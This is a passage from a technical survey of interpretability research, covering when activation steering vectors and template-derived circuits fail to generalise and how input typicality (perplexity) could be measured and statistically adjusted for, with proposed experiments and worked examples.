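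Braun and colleagues studied 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama model, using 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it. About a third of the test inputs were anti-steerable, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They made the vectors with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. No type was clearly best, even though vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86). The test prompts all had the same format, so the comparison doesn't show how well a vector works on unfamiliar inputs.

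Increasing the steering strength can overcome some of the resistance, but it can also make responses worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but it often made the model's responses incoherent or off topic.

Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of them, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task into a vector, so they were compared with the model's accuracy when it sees five examples in the prompt. Function vectors, which Shih and colleagues used, recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations with default settings, and in 52% after an extensive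 search for better settings. Task vectors did so in 35%. The third method, DoLa, adjusts the output by comparing layers instead of adding a vector. It clearly helped the original LLaMA on questions about common misconceptions but did little or nothing for most other models.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be partly responsible, but they didn't test this. None of these studies measured how typical its inputs were, so although the variation they found needs an explanation, it isn't evidence that typicality is the explanation.

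### What predicts successful steering

Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual differences a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) point in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlap little along the vector. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted in 2026), develops this work on the same model and datasets. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

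Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations).

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) correlated with steerability at 0.76. Part of this correlation could be mechanical, because a longer vector raises the SNR and pushes the activations further at any given λ. However, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, correlated with steerability nearly as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82 across the six models.

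These predictors describe whole datasets, so they can't be used to predict which inputs in a dataset will be hard to steer. They do suggest one way that typicality could matter, which would be easy to test. If a researcher made a vector from garbled questions, the activations might vary more for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, which would lower the SNR and probably give a worse vector.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a different predictor. Billa applied the model's output layer directly to activations in earlier layers and recorded how often the correct next word came out on top. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the best score in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Billa distinguishes three situations:

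- The model doesn't yet represent the concept in that layer, so no steering method can work there.
- The model represents the concept, but not in a form that the output layer can use directly. A difference of means fails, though a non-linear method might work.
- The concept is aligned with the output layer, and a difference of means usually works.

In two exceptions, the score was fairly high but steering did almost nothing. For odd and even numbers, the vector didn't point towards the word "odd", which ranked 13,440th among the tokens it promoted. For gender, the vector did point towards "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4. Billa concludes that this left little room for improvement. That explanation is doubtful, because a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6. The observed rise was 0.012, or only about 0.05 in log odds, so the vector was weak for some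 other reason.

The score was much higher for prompts that the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. Models are less accurate on rare facts, and rare relations less often have a good linear map, so steering may well be harder for facts that are rare in training. This is a guess, because Billa didn't measure frequency.

### The nearest evidence on typicality

No published study seems to stratify steering effects by the perplexity, corpus counts or embedding distance of the inputs. Hao and colleagues come closest to testing unfamiliar inputs. They made vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on Llama 3 8B and 70B with 540 new questions about nine behaviours. Some offered two options and others were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralize decisions in a crisis. The vectors worked on held-out questions from the original dataset but had no obvious effect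 on the new ones.

Hao and colleagues call the new questions out-of-distribution because they differ from the text used to make the vectors. But they are ordinary English questions, and may well be more typical of pretraining text than multiple-choice items with lettered options. The scoring could also have hidden some success, because Hao and colleagues multiplied two ratings that another model gave each response, one for the target behaviour and one for coherence. A vector that strengthened the behaviour but made the text slightly worse could therefore seem to have no effect.

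*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) provides evidence to the contrary. It computed vectors with one wording of the instructions and applied them with others, and steering a 1-billion-parameter Llama model remained about as effective. But the other wordings were paraphrases written by GPT-4.5, which are probably quite typical too.

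*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compares how well concepts can be steered with how common each concept's words are in a corpus, but it does not use the frequency of the input. The model it studies sends each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and is steered by changing which experts it uses. Steering was strong for religion and money, weak for law, and unreliable for the other six concepts, including food and medicine. Nine concepts, only three of which steered, are too few for this comparison to establish much.

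An existing dataset could be used to test, with little extra work, whether typicality predicts steering success. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, produced 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, using 150 concepts and the same 50 prompts for each. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weakly steered responses left out the concept and strongly steered ones were incoherent. The choice of prompt affected success less than the choice of concept. Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict success from the activations at the first few generated tokens, but they did not include typicality as an input. Anyone could compute the perplexity of the 50 prompts and compare it with their success rates. A null result would be only weak evidence against an effect, though, since 50 clean instructions probably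 cover a narrow range of typicality.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would make one vector from ordinary questions and apply it to several versions of each of many new questions. The versions could include the original, one with rarer words, and others with a few typos or an odd word order. The researcher would measure each version's perplexity with a base model, sort the versions into perplexity bands, and keep only questions with a version in every band. Differences in subject or difficulty then couldn't explain a difference in the vector's effect between bands. Comparing versions of the same question also avoids most of perplexity's weaknesses as a measure of typicality. The researcher should check that the model can still read the altered questions, for example by asking it to rewrite them correctly.

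The strength of the vector needs to be comparable across bands. Most current models rescale activations before each layer uses them, so the influence of a vector depends on its length relative to that of the activations. Suppose the vector has length 10 and the activations have length 50 for an ordinary question and 80 for a garbled one. The same vector is then a 20% change in the first case and a 12.5% change in the second, and it could seem less effective on garbled text for that reason alone. The researcher can avoid this by choosing λ separately for each input so that the ratio

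r = λ‖v‖ / ‖a(x)‖

is always the same. It would be best to repeat the experiment at several values of r, because typicality might matter only when steering is weak.

Untypical inputs may also make a model more fragile, so that any disturbance changes its answer. Each band therefore needs a control with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Random vectors can have sizeable effects. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's next-token probabilities more than an anger vector of the same length did, although the generated text looked normal. Random vectors may also be too weak a control. Shih and colleagues found that their Qwen model responded to several structured directions of equal length, not just the one for the task. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would be a useful second control.

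Finally, the researcher should record how probable the target behaviour is without steering. Steering can change this probability less when it starts near 0% or 100%, and the smaller change can be mistaken for an effect of typicality. The table shows the effect of adding exactly 1 to the log odds for every input.

| Probability before steering | Probability after steering | Change in percentage points |
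| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

Suppose a model shows the behaviour 95% of the time on ordinary questions but chooses between the two answers almost at random when the text is garbled. Steering would seem about seven times as effective on the garbled questions, even though the vector did the same thing in both cases. If garbling instead lowered the baseline from 50% to 2%, steering would seem to fail on untypical inputs.

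Measuring the effect in log odds solves the arithmetic problem, but the baseline can still matter. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The researcher should therefore also compare typical and untypical inputs that have similar baselines. Fan and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by excluding cases where the unsteered model already showed the concept. In a stratified experiment, that rule could remove more questions from one band than from another, so the researcher should keep or drop all versions of a question together.

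If steering is still weaker in the high-perplexity bands after these controls, the next step is to make a new vector from questions in those bands. If the new vector works well, the model represents the behaviour along a different direction for untypical text. If the new vector is also weak, the model may not represent the behaviour in a form that a single vector can change. Detecting a difference between bands takes many more inputs than detecting an average effect, so the 500 test questions that Braun and colleagues used for each behaviour may not be enough.

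## Circuits found on templates and tested on other text

A circuit is a claim about how a model carries out a whole task, so it should hold however someone words the task. But researchers usually find circuits using prompts from one or a few templates. Several recent studies have tested whether such circuits work on other prompts, though most did so without measuring how typical those prompts were.

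### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example is indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually find the circuit for this task in five steps:

1. They pair each clean prompt with an altered one that removes the clue. If a new name replaces the second "John", as in "Paul gave a drink to", the model has no reason to prefer Mary to John.
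2. They measure the behaviour by the logit difference m = logit(Mary) − logit(John).
3. They treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Its edges are the connections between them. The score of an edge is the change in m when that edge carries its value from the altered prompt and the rest of the model runs on the clean one.
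4. They average each edge's score over all the examples.
5. They keep the edges with the highest averages, adding more until the circuit is faithful enough. A common target is 0.8.

Llama 3.1 8B has about a million edges, so scoring every edge exactly on 600 examples would require about 1.2 billion runs of the model. Most researchers therefore use a fast approximation, which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of m.

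The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge set to its value from the altered prompt. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 3.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.2/3.8, or 0.84. The score can be above 1 or below 0.

Averaging the edge scores hides differences between inputs. An edge with a score of 0.5 on every prompt has the same average as one with a score of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. An edge that matters a lot, but only for the 2% of prompts with unusual wording, has a low average and will probably be left out of the circuit. The faithfulness score may not reveal the omission, because it is also an average, usually over test prompts from the same templates.

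Edge scores vary a lot across inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports that the standard deviation of exact scores for GPT-2 Small was often close to half the mean. With the fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

### Transfer between versions of a task

A circuit can be faithful to a dataset even if the model handles different parts of that dataset differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They found three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, each containing 5% of the model's edges.

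| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit therefore seems to contain two mechanisms rather than one shared mechanism, and its faithfulness does not show this.

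Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. The shortfall when a circuit moves from variant i to variant j is

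Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. A transfer failed if this shortfall was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
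| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each pair includes two transfers, so 100 of the 272 transfers failed. When transfer works in only one direction, the reason may often be that the circuit for the harder variant includes everything the easier one needs, but not the reverse. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. Even in those pairs, the circuits had a lot in common. Their median Jaccard index (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit) was 0.45, so each circuit shared about 62% of its edges with the other. Two random sets of 5% of the edges would have an index of about 0.03.

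Typicality is a poor explanation for one large failure to generalize. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for answering questions about the first of eight objects in boxes. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Both kinds of prompt have the same list format and differ mainly in which box the last sentence names, so their perplexities should be nearly equal. The drop in faithfulness must come from something else, such as how the model finds an object at the start or end of a list.

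The sequence-completion circuits transferred in all nine pairs. The prompts repeat a list of names, such as "David Mary John Sam Rachel", and stop just before the end of the last copy, so the model should continue with "Rachel". The variants differ in how many of the preceding names the model has to match. This is good evidence that a circuit can work beyond the exact pattern used to find it. But every variant is a list of repeated names, so the result does not show whether the circuit explains copying in ordinary prose.

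Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter for each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the groups matched the variants well. The resulting circuits clearly separated the variants in four of those pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It could still help researchers study typicality, because they could check whether the groups differ in perplexity without first choosing a cutoff for typical text.

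### Templates, paraphrases and resampling

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper division between templates. They studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the model should prefer "is" after "The book on the table" and "are" after "The books on the table". They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

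This figure is not comparable with the overlap of 0.45 above, because Rai and colleagues' circuits come from averages over 600 prompts and contain 5% of all edges, and large circuits overlap more easily than small ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of templates. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since two groups of templates would need only two circuits, and nobody knows how quickly the number of groups grows as researchers add templates.

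Méloux and colleagues compared rewording with resampling. In the resampling test, they drew new datasets at random, with replacement, from the original examples and repeated the circuit search on each. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs.

| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
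| New examples from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, circuits were more stable under paraphrase than under resampling. This may be partly because the averages cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the last row leaves out one of the three tasks. Some circuits were also tiny, with 3 to 33 edges in the Llama results they list. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of only 0.71.

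The resampling result still matters for comparisons between circuits from typical and untypical prompts. Circuits from two random samples of the same prompts could have an overlap as low as 0.56, so finding that overlap between typical and untypical prompts would not by itself show an effect of typicality. The comparison needs a baseline from resampling within each band. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

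Wu and colleagues identify another problem with measuring faithfulness on single prompts. Unfaithfulness, |1 − f|, was as high as 20 for a prompt whose circuit was not obviously bad. The main cause is that the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero when the full model gives the right answer only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one. Suppose the baseline is 0 and a circuit's logit difference is 0.5 lower than the full model's. Faithfulness is then 0.88 if the full model's difference is 4, but −4 if it is 0.1.

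A model may be less confident in its answer on untypical prompts, which could easily make normalized faithfulness erratic even if the circuit's absolute error stayed the same. Researchers can check for this by also reporting the unnormalized error, |m(G) − m(C)|.

### A grammar circuit tested on Wikipedia sentences

Other evidence suggests that a circuit found on one template can work well on different sentences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The researchers used sentences in which a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, such as those beginning "The guard near the doctors", to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head.

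The circuit was tested for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb form that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced with their averages. To measure sufficiency, the circuit's activations are replaced with those from the same sentence with its subject switched from singular to plural, or the reverse. Sufficiency is 100% if this shifts the preference between verb forms as much as changing the subject itself would.

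| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing before the verb | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

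This small circuit's sufficiency also stayed above 80% with new subjects, new verbs, extra adjectives or an introductory phrase. But it fell to 42% when Yao and colleagues put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The full model still strongly preferred the correct verb, so it must have carried some of the information outside the circuit. Eight of the circuit's neurons act at the last token before the verb and may depend on that token being a noun.

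Sentences with "often" in them are ordinary, so this failure is probably due to sentence structure, not typicality. The Wikipedia test has the opposite weakness, because its sentences vary a great deal in vocabulary but much less in structure. Most of them start with "The", a noun and a prepositional phrase, much like the original template. Yao and colleagues also chose sentences in which the subject and verb are each a single token, which excludes many rare words.

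Together, the tests show that the circuit works on natural sentences with familiar structures, but they don't show whether it works on untypical text. Anyone could get a first answer by computing the perplexity of each of the 80 sentences and comparing it with the circuit's effect on that sentence. The perplexities probably vary widely, since the sentences range from "The family of four" to a long phrase about pilots licensed to fly powered aircraft in 2005. Pythia's training corpus is also public, so the same comparison could use corpus counts.

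### Heads studied on web text and on random tokens

Researchers can also start from a large sample of ordinary text instead of a task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. Earlier studies of the indirect-object task had found that some heads, including this one, lowered the score of the correct name, which seemed to make no sense. On web text, the head's behaviour turned out to be useful. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head finds the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

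McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It also explains the puzzle in the indirect-object task. Other heads copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, and this head suppresses the copy as usual, even though here the copy is correct. A researcher who had seen only the template might have concluded that the head's function was to suppress correct answers.

To test the explanation, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence D between the original and changed predictions, and compared this with removing the head's direct effect entirely:

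effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect removed).

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect on OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's pretraining data. This supports a much broader claim than a template could, because the sample contains each kind of text roughly as often as the model saw it in training. But rare kinds of text are also rare in the sample, so the explanation could fail completely on them with little change to the average. McDougall and colleagues also sorted the text into 100 groups by how much the head mattered. In the group where the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of its effect. Sorting the same text by perplexity would show whether the explanation also holds on atypical inputs.

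Induction heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they attend to the earlier B and make B more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which are far from the pretraining distribution. According to *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), this choice is partly meant to avoid confounding from normal token statistics.

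*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a typical test. The test repeats a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measures how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the current one in earlier copies. In Llama 3 8B, about 3% of heads had an average score of at least 0.3, and some scored up to 0.98.

A high score on random tokens shows that a head can copy without relying on familiar phrases, which is stronger evidence of a general rule than copying common phrases. But it doesn't show how much of what the head does on ordinary text is copying. The test can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that matched patterns in real text scored anomalously low on random sequences without a start-of-text token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model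 that handles both speech and text, random speech tokens and random text tokens gave a similar distribution of heads but scores of different strength.

Repetition lowers perplexity, so these prompts can also look typical by that measure. Suppose a prompt contains four copies of a sequence whose tokens are drawn at random from about 120,000 possibilities. Each token in the first copy has an average surprisal of at least 11.7 nats, but a model that copies perfectly has almost no surprisal on the other three. The average over the whole prompt could then be as low as 2.9 nats, a perplexity of about 19, which is typical of ordinary prose. Researchers should therefore compute perplexity on the first copy only.

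### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Research on factual recall has the clearest example of an average that hides several mechanisms. Much of it uses causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the subject's name, which makes the correct answer less probable, then restores the original activations at one place in the model at a time. The places where this raises the answer's probability most are supposedly where the model processes the fact. Earlier work with this method pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

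Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, argue that a model can complete a factual sentence in several ways. For example, it may have learned where Astrid Lindgren was born, or it may guess Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. They built a dataset for each of four situations and traced GPT-2 XL on all four datasets.

| Situation | How they selected examples | Where restoring activations helped most |
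| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a fact | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Plausible answers that change with the wording of the question | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Heuristics | Consistent answers about invented people | No particular place |
| Exact recall | Correct, consistent answers about popular subjects | Middle-layer MLPs, last token of the subject |

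Only exact recall shows the pattern from earlier work. But when Saynova and colleagues averaged over a mix of 330 examples of recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the result also showed that pattern, even though 67% of the examples did not show it when analysed separately. They suggest that recall may dominate the average because the model is more confident in those answers. Results for two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

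This problem may affect published results. The original causal-tracing study relied on 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that the model probably used heuristics for 510 of them, and that 365 were about subjects too obscure for it to have memorized the fact. So checking that the model answers correctly, as most circuit studies do, doesn't ensure that it always reaches its answers in the same way.

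The study comes closer than the others here to measuring typicality, because it uses Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model has memorized a fact, but it uses them to select examples, not as a covariate. Recall examples are about popular subjects and heuristic examples are about people who do not exist, so popularity and mechanism vary together. A researcher could separate the two by splitting recall examples into popularity bands. If the pattern were just as strong for the least popular subjects, it would depend on whether the model knows the fact, not on how often the subject appeared in training.

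Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, found a similar division without using fixed templates. They had a language model write a different passage for each question, then edited the passages so that the answer had to come either from the text or from the memory of the model under study. Answering from the text relied mainly on about 10 attention heads, while answering from memory required more than 30, and the two circuits overlapped little.

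Typicality could explain part of that difference. A passage in the first condition might state fluently that the Space Needle is in New York, while the second condition replaces the city's name with a punctuation mark, which makes the text much stranger. Basu and colleagues did not compare the perplexity of the two sets, though that would be an easy check.

### Adding perplexity to a transfer test

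Of these studies, only Saynova et al. measured how typical the prompts were, using page views. Rai et al., Wu et al. and Méloux et al. varied structure or wording, while Yao et al. and McDougall et al. tested natural text without scoring how typical it was. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did group its copying prompts by token frequency, but its result for rare tokens concerned the models' behaviour, not their circuits.

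Rai and colleagues' data would be the easiest place to start, because they have already computed the shortfall for every pair of variants. A researcher could score the clean prompts of each variant with a base model, take the average log-perplexity p, and fit the regression

Δ(i→j) = α + β₁(pⱼ − pᵢ) + β₂|pⱼ − pᵢ| + error,

with separate intercepts for each model, task and type of variation. A positive β₁ would mean that circuits lose more faithfulness when they move to less predictable text than when they move to more predictable text. A positive β₂ would mean that a difference in either direction is harmful. For example, if β₁ were 0.2 and β₂ were zero, doubling the perplexity would add 0.14 to the expected shortfall.

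The 272 transfers are not independent, because each variant appears in several of them, so an ordinary standard error would be too small. A safer test would be to shuffle the perplexities among variants of the same type many times, refit the regression each time, and count how often the coefficient is as large as the real one.

The questions about different positions in a list would be a useful control in this regression. Their perplexities are nearly equal but their shortfalls are sometimes large, so they show how much circuits can differ for reasons unrelated to typicality. Most of the other variants change structure and typicality together. For example, using three people instead of two makes the indirect-object prompt longer and harder as well as less common. Even a clear positive coefficient would therefore be weak evidence that typicality was the cause.

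New variants could separate the two. A researcher could keep the template fixed and replace common names with rare ones, or "store" with a less common word for a shop. Typos would also work if the clean and altered prompts contain the same ones, so that their tokens still line up. The altered prompts need their own perplexity scores because they supply the activations for everything outside the circuit. In the example above, the altered prompt unexpectedly introduces a third name, so it may already be less typical than the clean one.

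Before comparing circuits, the researcher should check that the model still gives the right answer on the atypical variants and that its logit difference is not close to zero. If a circuit found on common names were much less faithful on rare names than on a fresh sample of common ones, that would be direct evidence that typicality affects the circuit. Searching for a new circuit on the rare names would show whether the model uses different components for them or no small circuit explains its behaviour there.

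## Adjusting for typicality, and when adjustment misleads

Once every input has a typicality score, a researcher has to decide how to use it. Epidemiologists face the same decision when they compare groups of patients who differ in age, and most of their methods and warnings also apply to probes, steering vectors and circuits. An adjustment can remove a false association, but it can also hide a real one or create a new false one.

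Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that interpretability researchers start by naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it. For a truth probe, one estimand is its accuracy on ordinary web text. Another is how well it separates true statements from equally typical false ones. These quantities can differ greatly, and they call for different procedures.

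### Four procedures

| Procedure | What it needs | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | True and false statements with nearly the same typicality | The difference between true and false statements, among those that have a match |
| Stratification | Enough true and false statements in every band | A separate result for each band |
| Regression with an interaction term | A correct assumption about the shape of the relationship | How the result changes with typicality |
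| Reweighting | A result for each band and a stated mix of inputs | The average result for that mix |

Matching pairs true statements with false ones of similar typicality and discards any left unpaired, which can waste a lot of data. In the earlier example, where 80% of the true statements but only 20% of the false ones were typical, matching would keep only 400 of the 1,000 statements.

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, used both matching and regression. Andric derived directions from brain recordings of people listening to stories, and found one that separated words for animate things from words for inanimate things. After Andric regressed out word frequency, surprisal and length, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations. In matched sets of words, they differed by 0.70. The two figures can differ because matching leaves out words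 that have no counterpart. Another direction, closely tied to word frequency, separated the groups by only 0.13 standard deviations after the regression, a difference that chance could explain.

Stratification keeps all the data and shows the results directly. Its main weakness is that the researcher has to choose the cutoffs between bands. Regression avoids cutoffs by using the typicality score itself. For a truth probe, the equation could be

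sᵢ = β₀ + β₁yᵢ + β₂tᵢ + β₃yᵢtᵢ + εᵢ,

where sᵢ is the probe's score for statement i, yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and tᵢ is the statement's log-perplexity minus the average log-perplexity. The gap between true and false statements is then β₁ + β₃t. If β₁ is 2 and β₃ is −0.5, the gap is 2 at average log-perplexity and about 1.65 when perplexity is twice as high. Leaving out the interaction term β₃yᵢtᵢ would force the gap to be the same everywhere. The regression could still adjust for confounding, but it couldn't detect effect modification.

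Subtracting the average from log-perplexity makes β₁ easier to interpret. Without that step, β₁ would be the gap for text with a log-perplexity of zero, meaning text the model predicts with complete certainty.

A single interaction term can also average together effects that go in opposite directions. In White and Arase's grammar tests, replacing common words with very rare ones lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on one kind of passive sentence but raised it by 2.6 points on one kind of sentence with "there". They conclude that frequency effects arise from how a word's rarity, what the model has learned about the word and the familiarity of the construction interact. A regression that pools several kinds of sentence should therefore let the effect of typicality vary between them.

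Reweighting answers a question about a particular mix of inputs. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 95% on typical statements, 80% on moderately typical ones and 60% on untypical ones. If 80% of the inputs are typical, 15% moderately typical and 5% untypical, its average accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 91%.

With a 30/40/30 mix, it is

0.30 × 95% + 0.40 × 80% + 0.30 × 60% = 78.5%.

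A developer who tests a probe on clean sentences and then uses it on messages full of typos and slang could see its accuracy drop by 12.5 points, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed.

The reweighted figure is less precise when the test set contains few examples from a band that is common in the target mix. With 1,000 test statements in the 80/15/5 mix, the standard error of the 91% figure is about 0.9 points. Reweighting the same results to the 30/40/30 mix raises the standard error to about 2.5 points, mostly because only 50 of the statements are untypical.

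Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each band stays the same in the new setting. If the untypical test statements contain typos but those in the new setting contain rare names, a researcher has no reason to expect 60% accuracy on both. Averaging across bands works for accuracy but not for AUC, because AUC also compares true statements in one band with false statements in another. To estimate AUC for a new mix, a researcher has to weight the individual statements and recompute it.

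### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on what causes what. Researchers often draw their assumptions about this as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

| Role of the middle variable | Diagram | Adjust for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | truth label ← typicality → probe score | Yes |
| Mediator | typos → typicality → probe errors | Not when estimating the total effect of typos |
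| Collider | typicality → correct answer ← strong representation | No |

The way researchers build datasets can make typicality a confounder. If they take true statements from an encyclopedia and make up the false ones, the true statements will probably be more typical. Adjusting for typicality removes the resulting spurious association.

In a study of typos, by contrast, typicality is a mediator. Typos make a statement less typical, and this may cause the probe to fail. Comparing clean and misspelled statements with the same perplexity removes this part of the effect, which the study was meant to measure. If the probe still does worse on the misspelled statements, something else must be responsible, such as illegible names. That direct effect can be worth knowing, but it isn't the total effect of typos.

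A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and adjusting for it creates an association between them. Suppose half of the facts in a dataset are typical and half are not, and the model represents half of each group strongly, so typicality and strength are unrelated. Now suppose the model answers a question correctly if the fact is typical (because it can guess from common phrases) or strongly represented. If the researcher keeps only the questions that the model answers correctly, half of the remaining typical facts are strongly represented, but all of the remaining atypical ones are. The model would then seem to represent atypical facts more strongly.

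Many interpretability studies apply this filter because they want to explain how a model gets the right answer. The filter causes fewer problems when a researcher compares versions of the same statement and filters on the model's answer to the clean version, since a typo added later can't affect that answer. It can still cause problems in comparisons between common and rare facts.

Borger and Ramesh (2025), in *Let's DAG in*, warn against such "bad controls" in research on animal behaviour. They examined 245 articles from two journals and found only one that included a causal diagram. Most articles that controlled for extra variables did not explain why this was necessary, or gave only a general reason such as biological relevance.

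The data alone can't show whether a covariate is a confounder or a mediator. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) uses a health survey to compare people who met the recommended level of physical activity with people who did not. The active group's average level of HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, was lower by 2.7 units before adjustment, 1.7 after adjustment for age, sex and education, and 1.5 after further adjustment for obesity. If obesity makes people less active, it is a confounder and 1.5 is the better estimate, but if activity prevents obesity, then obesity is a mediator and 1.7 is better.

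A drop in a probe's performance after adjusting for perplexity is just as ambiguous. But interpretability researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists, because they can usually rewrite their inputs. Making a statement less typical without changing its truth value gives better evidence about cause and effect than any adjustment of existing data.

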